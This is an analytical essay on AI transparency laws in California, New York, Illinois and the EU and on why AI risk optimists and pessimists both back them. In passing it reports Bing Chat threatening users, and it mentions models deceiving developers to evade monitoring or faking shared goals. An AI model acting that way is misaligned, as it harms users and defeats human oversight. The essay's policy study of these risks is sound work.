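# Transparency mandates as common ground between AI risk optimists and pessimists

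## Who disagrees about AI risk, and what disclosure laws require

A transparency mandate is a law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their models, their safety practices or incidents involving their systems. Some mandates require developers to publish this information (publication duties), and others require them to report it to a government body, often in confidence (reporting duties). Both apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California enacted the first such American state law for frontier developers in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed, and the European Union has comparable rules. People who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely and people who fear one have both supported such laws, though they want very different things from AI policy in general.

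### The two camps

The two sides disagree about the risk of catastrophe, not about whether AI does any harm at all. To count as a catastrophe under California's law, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Many of the people who worry most fear far worse, up to a permanent loss of human control over AI systems.

Optimists, in the sense used here, think such a catastrophe is too unlikely or too remote to justify strict limits on AI development now. An optimist can think that chatbots spread falsehoods and that hiring software discriminates without seeing a case for restricting what the largest developers build.

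People hold this position for different reasons. Some doubt that AI will become very powerful, at least soon, and distrust forecasts that it will. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI is not meaningful, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should keep to existing rules until researchers understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects both statements, along with similar ones from politicians, and warns against treating the people who made them as a single bloc.

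Other optimists expect AI to become very powerful and think that people can manage it. They may accept every forecast a pessimist makes about AI's capabilities, but they expect engineers to find and fix faults in weaker systems before building stronger ones, and they expect courts, insurers and customers to punish carelessness. In their view, slowing AI down does serious harm because it delays the medical and scientific advances that powerful AI would bring.

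Pessimists think catastrophe is likely enough to justify strong measures now or soon. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten can be a pessimist in this sense, since few people would board an aircraft with those odds of crashing. Their fears include terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, AI systems carrying out cyberattacks on their own, and systems escaping their developers' control. Pessimists also tend to take little comfort from a good record so far. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986, and that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect the warnings.

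Experts disagree about AI risk. After vetoing an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned a study from a group of academics. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) drew on an international assessment by 96 experts, who were split over whether AI abilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with some evidence for each view. Some thought the gravest risks were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months. The public is also divided. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians cited in the report, 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited.

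### Choosing rules before the harms are visible

Legislators who want to act on AI risk have to choose rules for systems that nobody has built yet. If they act early, on thin evidence, the rules may turn out useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may happen first, and some harms are irreversible. The international assessment calls this the "evidence dilemma".

The dilemma is harder for some risks than for others. Bommasani and colleagues list scams, fake intimate images, biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms with clear evidence behind them. They list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks for which the evidence, in mid-2025, was unclear but growing. The two camps disagree mostly about this second group.

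Evidence about AI also becomes outdated quickly. The same California report, published in June 2025, listed multi-day programming projects among the tasks that models could not carry out on their own. By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If a legislature had based its rules on the earlier finding, those rules would have been outdated before most of its members' next election.

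Developers have most of the evidence about AI risk. They test models before release, see how customers use them afterwards, and alone know what their unreleased models can do. They also decide what to tell the public. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI disclosed that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Both disclosures were voluntary. By contrast, Microsoft released a chatbot called Bing Chat in February 2023 that sometimes threatened users. Microsoft patched the problem but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on its cause.

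Besides embarrassment, companies have a legal reason to stay silent about risks. A company can lose a lawsuit because of an internal memo that described a danger years earlier, so lawyers commonly advise clients to be careful about writing such things down. Without a legal duty to document risks, a prudent company may therefore have less written evidence of them than its engineers could supply. People disagree about whether limited evidence is itself a reason to pass disclosure rules.

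### From publishing a document to banning a model

Governments can do a good many things to an AI developer, and disclosure is at the gentle end.

A publication duty lets a developer build and release what it likes as long as it publishes certain documents on its website. A reporting duty is more intrusive because it can cover matters that no company would willingly publish, such as a failed safeguard or the risks of a model that only its own staff use. The order of these two is debatable, since a confidential report may be less painful than a public one. An audit is more intrusive still, because an outsider reads the company's records and checks whether what it says about itself is true. Under licensing, the developer needs permission to train or release a model, which an official can refuse, while a ban forbids it entirely.

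Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits *what* developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits *how* they do it. In their food example, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is a process regulation because the manufacturer can use as much salt as it likes but must print the amount on the label. Publication duties, reporting duties and audits are process rules. Bans are substantive, and so is any licence that an official can withhold because a model looks too dangerous.

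A duty to test a model before release is a process rule, but it becomes substantive if the law also bans the sale of models that fail. The AI bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing some models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in a comparison of state bills. The law as later amended does not include that substantive rule.

Labelling rules also need enforcement. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces American nutrition labelling from 1973, when the Food and Drug Administration proposed standard labels, and finds that the system leaves much to private companies and offers weak remedies when a label is wrong. How well an AI disclosure law works therefore depends on who has to disclose, what they have to disclose, how soon, and what happens if they lie.

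### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the model for the other American laws. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The details below come from the text of California SB 53 (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Under the act, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later rounds of training. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties, and all of the civil penalties that the attorney general can seek, apply only to large frontier developers.

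A large frontier developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's abilities dangerous, what it does when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models used only internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

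When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. For smaller companies, the report contains little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

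The act requires a company to follow the framework it has published, and the state can sue if the company does not. This makes the company's voluntary commitments binding, but the company still chooses what they are, because the act does not specify where to set danger thresholds or how safe a model has to be.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from public records requests, but the public gets an anonymized yearly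 summary, starting in 2027.

The definition of an incident is narrower than the term suggests. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work) and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. If a frontier model's weights were stolen, the developer would have nothing to report under these clauses until someone was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

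The whistleblower rules are meant to reveal some of what official reports miss. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop these employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act, and may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

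Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the act. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act borrows most of California's definitions and much of its wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Compared with California's law, the New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours), a higher penalty for repeat violations, and no whistleblower section. It also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator add reporting or publication requirements by rule.

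The New York act bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement is closer to business registration than to a licensing system like drug approval, because the act asks for the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the clause sets no safety test.

Illinois has a similar filing rule but, unlike the other two states, also requires audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, give that auditor its unredacted records, and publish the report with redactions. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's framework and disclosure requirements, but the act does not require the auditor to assess whether the model is safe.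 No other American jurisdiction requires such an audit, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), though a New York senator introduced a State Senate bill (2026) in May to add yearly outside verification there.

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. They disclose more of the information to the regulator and less of it to the public than in California.

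| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | In use; the AI Act duties behind it are in force |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
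| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public | To the regulator; public summary where needed |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Outside check | Company describes its own practice | Company describes its own practice | Yearly compliance audit | Outside model evaluation, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Signatories promise not to retaliate |
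| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ more than anything else in the table. A company with $10 billion in yearly turnover risks up to $300 million in Europe and $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

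In early December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws that developers already have to obey, but the other two matter even before they take effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states together have set a national standard in practice, because frontier developers offer their models nationwide and the laws impose largely the same duties. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

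Congress has passed no equivalent. A presidential order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. Several states narrowed or withdrew their laws, but Dunne notes that the order did not stop these three. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives circulated a draft that would turn the three-state model into federal law. In mid-November, Londono (2026) was still discussing federal AI legislation as a task for the newly elected Congress in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

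## The argument that both camps should support disclosure

Supporters of disclosure laws have argued that optimists and pessimists should both back them without settling their dispute first. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. Evidence about the risks of advanced AI is thin, and developers hold most of it.
2. Disclosure laws would bring out evidence that bears on the dispute between the camps.
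3. These laws cost little, and legislatures can repeal them if they work badly.
4. Each camp gains from the evidence by its own lights, that is, given its own beliefs and values.
5. Passing a disclosure law does not displace anything better.

If all five hold, someone who expects AI to go well and someone who expects disaster both have a reason to vote for the same bill.

California's law has done little to change who holds the evidence. In August 2026, eight months after the law took effect, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* still described public disclosure about the science and practice of AI development as "minimal". The gaps included information on how far each company had automated its own research and what had gone wrong in the process.

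Whether disclosure would reveal *relevant* evidence is also a factual question, but a harder one, because a document can be new and accurate without changing anyone's opinion.

The premise that disclosure costs little is partly a value judgment. A company's spending on reports can be estimated, but whether it is "little" depends on what else the company could have done with the money and time. An optimist who expects AI to cure diseases may believe that even a short delay would mean more deaths. Legislators can always legally repeal a disclosure law, but if it creates an office and a compliance industry, the people who work in them will have a reason to keep it.

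Whether each camp gains from disclosure depends on that camp's values, and one can check this without sharing them. A libertarian might welcome a better-informed public but dislike the larger regulator that comes with disclosure. Someone already certain about AI risk learns little from any report and gains only if it persuades others.

The camps' disagreement matters again for the claim about displacement. An optimist may think that having no AI law at all would be better than a disclosure mandate, while a pessimist may prefer licensing or an international agreement to slow down. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A pessimist who thinks legislators will pass only one AI law this decade has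 reason to hold out for something like that. Anyone making the argument for disclosure therefore has to satisfy each camp separately on this point, and what reassures one may well alarm the other.

### Two opponents on SB 1047

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Dean Ball, a think-tank analyst, criticized the bill, while Daniel Kokotajlo supported it. Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI that April because he no longer trusted the company to deal responsibly with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at nearly everything. In October the two set out what they agreed on in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which also ran in *Time* magazine.

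They still disagreed about the bill. But neither claimed to know how far AI would get in the next decade, and both thought that the companies best placed to find out had largely stopped publishing their research. They argued that an uninformed public could pass harmful laws, or do nothing when some response was needed. Optimists mostly fear the harmful laws and pessimists the inaction, so better information would help with both.

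Under one of the four measures they proposed, a company would tell the public when it first saw a model reach a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan. It would disclose only that the model had the capability, and could keep the method secret. A federal body, the AI Safety Institute, could make the announcement without naming the company. In a joint interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, Ball used Anthropic's safety levels as an example. If the company became convinced that a model had moved from level 2 to level 3, the public would hear about it. However, a company with vague or very high thresholds would seldom have anything to announce.

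Companies would also publish the documents that describe how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI already did with its "model spec" and Anthropic with its constitution. Users could then tell a fault from an intended behavior, and outsiders could spot mistakes in the documents, much as they do in open-source software. Ball and Kokotajlo thought the strongest reason was democratic: people deserve to know which principles companies are training into systems that may end up throughout the economy and government. Kokotajlo's example in the interview was Google's Gemini, whose hidden instructions made it put racially diverse people into pictures when users had not asked for them. He found that episode silly, but he found it "terrifying" that only a few people might know the real instructions of an AGI that everybody consults.

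A third proposal was for companies to publish redacted safety cases, which are developers' written explanations of why their systems are safe. No regulator would have to approve them, but scientists and the public could look for flaws. Kokotajlo told The Cognitive Revolution that one paragraph would be enough for a model like GPT-4, since it was too weak to take over anything. For much stronger systems, he wanted many pages, with experiments showing that a model was not just pretending to share its developers' goals.

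The last measure was legal protection for whistleblowers, with SB 1047's final text as the starting point. Ball considered this essential because, without government audits, someone inside a company has to report when the company breaks its own safety plan. Kokotajlo knew the difficulty firsthand, having risked his vested shares by refusing to sign exit papers that barred him from disparaging OpenAI. He kept the shares in the end. Both admitted that a company might push out likely whistleblowers before they had anything to report. Ball said he was betting that enough of the 250 or so people who really matter in the industry had integrity and were too valuable to lose.

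The proposal gives limited support to two of the five premises, those about cost and evidence. Ball and Kokotajlo described transparency as "lower-downside" than other regulation but gave no figures. Their proposal also leaves out information that Kokotajlo said would change his mind. He told the interviewer that he could forecast AGI much better if he knew exactly how Anthropic had trained its computer-using agent and how OpenAI had trained its o1 model. The proposal deliberately keeps those details secret because Ball in particular did not want to give away companies' intellectual property.

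The proposal is more useful on another question that divides them. Ball leaned towards thinking that developers can "muddle through" on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) by fixing faults as they appear. Kokotajlo thought this worked for current models but would fail around AGI, when one mistake could be irreversible. Ball said that he did not know who was right, that only the companies could investigate the question properly, and that their incentives pushed them to assume muddling through would work. Published safety cases would at least show whether the companies had investigated it.

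The two also wanted disclosure for different purposes. Ball thought the next few years should run mostly on self-governance because he doubted that anyone could write good rules for them. He saw disclosure as a way to improve everyone's incentives without such rules. Kokotajlo wanted to move decisions from companies to government, and saw disclosure as preparation for heavier and more competent regulation. When the interviewer suggested that outsiders should test models during training, Kokotajlo agreed at once. Ball preferred private evaluators, and compared them to the insurers that merchants developed to deal with shipwrecks.

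The article also allows each measure to be either a law or a voluntary commitment, so signing it did not commit Ball to a transparency mandate.

### The joint essay of November 2025

A year later Kokotajlo reached a similar agreement with optimists of a different kind. Ball expects AI to become very capable, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* that its effects will arrive about as gradually as those of electricity or the internet. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. In November 2025 these five and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk.

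The essay grew out of a July 2025 workshop on the automation of AI research, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET later wrote that some observers see this automation as the start of a rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini spent two days at the workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted the essay from his conversations with the others, who revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

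Half of the essay's points are forecasts, and the rest concern policy. The writers agree that alignment remains unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want governments to build technical expertise, and they think AI's spread through the economy is generally good. They also agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

They went further on disclosure than Ball and Kokotajlo had. They wrote that developers should be *required* to be open about their safety measures, and that independent auditors should evaluate the safety of systems during training and at the end of it. They also called for stronger whistleblower protections, detailed reports from developers on why they believe their systems are safe, and safe harbors to protect outside researchers who study the systems. Companies, they said, should quickly tell the public about capability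 trends, the rules they try to instill in their models, their alignment and control methods, and any safety incidents. These proposals go further than even the compliance audits in the Illinois act.

The writers considered transparency policies sensible "in any possible future world" and useful even if AI never automated its own research. They were thus arguing that each camp would benefit by its own standards.

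The two sides still disagree on much. Kapoor and Narayanan think other ways of controlling AI will help even where alignment falls short. The *AI 2027* writers accept this for weaker systems but expect those controls to fail against superhuman ones, which makes alignment far more important to them. The two sides also disagree about whether a company could build in a laboratory "strong AGI", a system able to do virtually everything people do. Kapoor and Narayanan think this would take long experience in the outside world, which would limit the pace. The two sides also interpret benchmark scores differently, since the *AI 2027* writers treat some of them as important evidence of how close AI is to automating research. The group said it was working on metrics that could show early on which of the two futures was arriving.

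These texts show that people with very different expectations can agree on a list. They are weak evidence about the camps as a whole, because everyone involved had chosen to look for agreement and Kokotajlo is the leading pessimist in both. They also provide little evidence about investors such as Martin Casado, who wants governments to keep to existing rules for now.

### A different coalition

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, wanted to reconcile "doomers", who fear that AI could end humanity, with "ethicists", who worry about harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions for data laborers. Both groups already wanted regulation, but Arnold and Toner complained that they spent their energy attacking each other while technology companies lobbied against any rules at all. People sometimes treat this proposal as an example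 of the agreement between AI risk optimists and pessimists, although it joins different groups.

They suggested policies that each group could support for its own reasons. These included disclosure about training data, internal test results and risk management; a public system for tracking incidents, backed by government investigators; and third-party audits, which federal agencies could require for some of the AI they buy. They also wanted more expertise in government, better methods of measuring AI systems, and clear rules on who pays when AI does harm.

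This coalition can readily accept most of the five premises. Both groups already believe that regulation's benefits can outweigh its burdens, and neither thinks having no AI law would be better. Optimists about catastrophic risk need persuading of both points, except those who are also ethicists. The coalition's two groups also need different information. A person who worries about discrimination wants to know about hiring software and the data behind it, and may find little of use in a report on catastrophic risk from a frontier model.

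### What kind of agreement this is

People can support the same law for incompatible reasons, and political theorists have several accounts of how they do it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls one common form of such agreement an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle on a result, and on a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on the deeper principle (*Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, 1994). For example, people who think we owe something to nature and people who think an obscure plant might yield a medicine can support the same statute protecting endangered species.

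Sunstein also describes the opposite kind of agreement, in which people share a principle but disagree about how it applies. Everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about abortion. "AI companies should be transparent" can easily become this kind of agreement. Even Ball and Kokotajlo understood "safety case" differently. Ball took it to mean an explanation of why a model fits the company's safety plan, while Kokotajlo took it to mean an explanation of why the disasters people fear will not happen. A company with a poor plan could meet Ball's definition but not Kokotajlo's.

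One of Sunstein's examples resembles California's approach. The US Sentencing Commission's members could not agree on whether punishment should reflect what criminals deserve or what deters crime, so they based their guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences. California's legislators similarly avoided deciding how safe a model must be, and instead held companies to their own frameworks. Sunstein warns that agreement on a rule does not make the rule good, and that the commission may have copied old ignorance and prejudice into its guidelines. A law that enforces companies' own promises likewise adopts any flaws in them.

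He sees two relevant advantages in such an agreement. The first is that the losing side gives up one decision but keeps its larger view, so an optimist can vote for disclosure without conceding that catastrophe is likely. The second is that the agreement leaves room for new facts. This is especially useful for AI because the camps disagree largely about what will happen. While no discovery about an owl will settle whether nature has value in itself, some discoveries about AI could show that one camp was wrong.

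Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. Like Arnold and Toner, they wanted to reconcile people concerned with present harms and people concerned with long-term ones. They argued that an incompletely theorized agreement makes sense when a dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. They cited nanotechnology as a warning, because a public quarrel in 2003 between two leading figures, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, reduced the field to a caricature and deprived it of a chance to influence policy. They contrasted this with the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, kept to a few concrete goals, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. They also noted that campaigns to regulate military AI had already brought together people with present and long-term concerns.

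Their conditions fit optimists and pessimists less well. Optimists typically deny that the problem is urgent, as Stix and Maas foresaw some people would. The case for disclosure therefore has to rest on its being a small burden, since an optimist can accept an undemanding precaution against a danger they think remote. And if disclosure produces decisive evidence, the dispute is intractable only until then. Stix and Maas call such agreements a "stopgap". They warn that an agreement may break down without notice when a new question comes up, and that settling early on one policy may end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better one. This last danger directly challenges the premise about displacement.

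In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) asks how citizens with opposed religions and philosophies can agree for generations on one set of principles of justice. In an overlapping consensus, each group accepts the principles on moral grounds drawn from its own outlook. A believer may support religious freedom because her faith demands toleration, while a follower of John Stuart Mill may support it because he values individuality. Since each supports the principle for its own sake, neither will drop it if their group becomes the majority.

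Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, which resembles a treaty between rival states. Each state keeps the treaty while doing so serves its interests, but is ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that rulers should suppress heresy, so where they tolerated each other, toleration was likely to end once either side became dominant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, the shared rules in a modus vivendi are a person's second-best option, given the power of others, while in an overlapping consensus they are the person's first choice.

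Rawls's test also works for rules about safety reports, though they are a much smaller matter than principles of justice. The test is whether a camp would keep the disclosure law if it had the votes to do whatever it liked. The three accounts differ on whether it would, and on what happens when the facts or the questions change.

| Change | Incompletely theorized agreement | Overlapping consensus | Modus vivendi |
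|---|---|---|---|
| One camp gains the power to pass its preferred law | Uncertain, because nobody has said what the agreement rests on | The camp keeps disclosure, whatever else it passes | The camp drops or guts disclosure if it no longer needs the other side |
| Legislators face a new question, such as compulsory audits | Support may split without warning | Support for disclosure holds, even if people divide over audits | Each camp bargains for whatever its strength allows |
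| New evidence strongly favors one camp | People revise the rules case by case | Both camps still want disclosure, since they value it for its own sake | The favored camp presses for more and the other tries to hold the line |

Kokotajlo would probably pass Rawls's test, since the stricter regulation he wants would depend on disclosure. Kapoor and Narayanan probably would too, since they have said that transparency is useful whichever future arrives. Ball and Kokotajlo even share some moral ground, as both objected that developing world-changing AI in secret would be incompatible with republican government. A company that backs disclosure only to head off licensing would fail the test. So would a campaigner who backs it only as a step towards a ban and would lose interest in the reports once the ban passed.

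Ball's position is harder to classify. He had long warned that states would overregulate AI, and in 2025, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, he proposed that federal law override state AI regulation. That is consistent with the 2024 article he signed, because a federal law can include its own disclosure duties. But the article left open which government should impose the duties, or whether any should, so people who agreed on all four measures could still vote differently on that question.

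## What it means to call a policy no regrets

Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* writers all consider transparency a sensible policy in any future. People call such a policy "no regrets", meaning that it leaves things better than inaction whichever account of the future is true. The label is attractive because people can use it without first settling the argument about AI. But they use it for at least four different claims, some of which favor strict limits on AI over disclosure.

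### Measures worth taking anyway

The phrase "no regrets" comes from climate policy. On January 30, 1989, George H. W. Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, told delegates from more than 40 countries at the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that governments could probably not afford to wait until scientists had resolved every uncertainty about global warming. The Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel* reported that he wanted the first steps to be justified on their own merits. Energy efficiency was the usual example. It would cut carbon dioxide emissions and reduce dependence on foreign oil, so a country that improved its efficiency and then saw little warming would have lost nothing. *Jan 30, 1989*, a post on the climate history blog All Our Yesterdays, identifies Baker's speech with the "no regrets" approach.

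Bush made the same argument a year later in remarks to the panel (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). He listed tree planting, cleaner air rules and energy efficiency as steps that "make sense on their own merits" while research continued. The phrase "no regrets" then appeared in the title of a *Foreign Policy* article about his administration's proposals, Gray and Rivkin's *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (1991).

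The *Summary for Policymakers* of the IPCC's 1995 assessment later defined a no-regrets measure as one whose benefits, such as lower energy bills and less local pollution, at least equal its cost to society, *excluding* the benefits of limiting climate change. An AI disclosure law would meet the equivalent test if it were worth having even with zero risk of catastrophe.

Some economists doubted that such measures existed, since people would presumably have taken them already if they paid for themselves. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, from its 2001 assessment, traces the dispute to different assumptions. Researchers who studied particular technologies usually assumed that the economy was wasting energy, so some savings were free, while those who modeled the whole economy assumed that it was already efficient, so every cut in emissions cost money. A no-regrets measure can exist only if some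 market or institution is failing and governments can correct the failure for less than the correction is worth.

If disclosure is so useful, one can also ask why AI developers don't already do more of it. The likely reason is that most of the benefit goes to other people, while the company that publishes takes on the legal and commercial risk. This is the kind of market failure a no-regrets policy requires, but whether a law can correct it cheaply depends on the cost of compliance. The IPCC noted that most climate studies had left out some of the costs of implementation, and AI developers might well make the same complaint.

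Whether a policy seems worth doing anyway also depends on who is judging it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets* proposed removing regulations that held back energy-saving technology and ending energy subsidies, arguing that these reforms were desirable even if warming posed no danger. The institute's examples of such regulations included many environmental ones, which plenty of environmentalists would have wanted to keep.

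Not everyone thought no-regrets measures were enough. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, said at the time of Baker's speech that energy efficiency alone would not be sufficient, because fossil fuels supplied 80 to 85 percent of the world's energy and their use was growing. The IPCC's 1995 summary also found reasons to go beyond no regrets, including the risk of damage and people's aversion to that risk. The Bush administration still wanted clearer evidence before it made major long-term commitments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Ties Action on Environment to Economics*.

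### Where transparency falls in Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme

Narayanan and Kapoor used the phrase in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that governments should aim for resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so as to be better placed to limit the damage when it does. They sort resilience policies into four groups:

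- **Protecting society in general:** strengthening institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labor markets.
- **Building the capacity to respond:** research funding, technical expertise in government, AI literacy, international cooperation, and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI systems.
- **Defenses that help in any future:** early warning systems, legal protection for researchers, whistleblower protections and duties to report adverse events.
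- **Measures that suit one future better:** more competition, open model releases and several regulators instead of one. These would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

They call all but the last group "no regret". A law like California's includes measures from two of these groups. Its published frameworks build the capacity to respond, and its incident reports and whistleblower rules are defenses.

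The two writers recommend that governments go beyond no-regret policies and also pursue competition and open models, cautiously and while being ready to change course. They reject nonproliferation, their term for policies such as licensing that limit who can have powerful AI. Licensing might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market, which they consider a serious danger if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They therefore think compromise between the two worldviews is unlikely to work for most policies. Transparency is an exception because they consider it "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk.

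Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that work in any future partly because they distrust the usual method of choosing a policy, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the policy with the best total. They say that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, such as the accident data behind car insurance, or a precise model, such as the rules of poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so the estimates are personal judgments, and they often differ by factors of ten or more. The values are uncertain too. Some people consider extinction almost infinitely bad because of all the future lives it would prevent. It is also unclear how to quantify the harm when the state restricts people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people reject.

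This is a good reason not to base a law on somebody's estimate of 10 percent. But even without probabilities, someone has to judge whether disclosure helps or harms in each future, and by roughly how much.

### Better than inaction in every world

An example with invented numbers makes the different meanings of "no regrets" easier to compare. Suppose the risk from advanced AI is either mild or severe, and a legislature can pass only one policy. Higher scores are better, and doing nothing when the risk is mild scores zero.

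| Policy | Score if risk is mild | Score if risk is severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | −100 | 70 |
| Disclosure | +2 | −60 | 30 |
| Strict limits | −20 | −30 | 22 |

Disclosure does a little good if AI's risks turn out to be mild and gives people some warning if they are severe. Strict limits prevent more of the harm than disclosure does in the severe case, but they sacrifice useful technology in the mild one.

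The most demanding meaning of "no regrets" is what decision theorists call dominance. Economist Charles Manski's *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives the standard definition. If w(d, s) is the welfare that action d produces in state of the world s, then d weakly dominates another action c when w(d, s) ≥ w(c, s) in every state and w(d, s) > w(c, s) in at least one. Disclosure dominates inaction in the table because 2 is greater than 0 and −60 is greater than −100. Decision theorists generally agree that nobody should choose a dominated action, so anyone who accepts these scores should rule out inaction.

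Dominance suits a divided legislature because it requires little agreement. Nobody has to estimate how likely the severe world is. The camps can even disagree about the scores, as long as each scores disclosure above inaction in both columns. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) makes the general point that conclusions from weak assumptions can win wide consensus, while those that need strong assumptions may divide people sharply.

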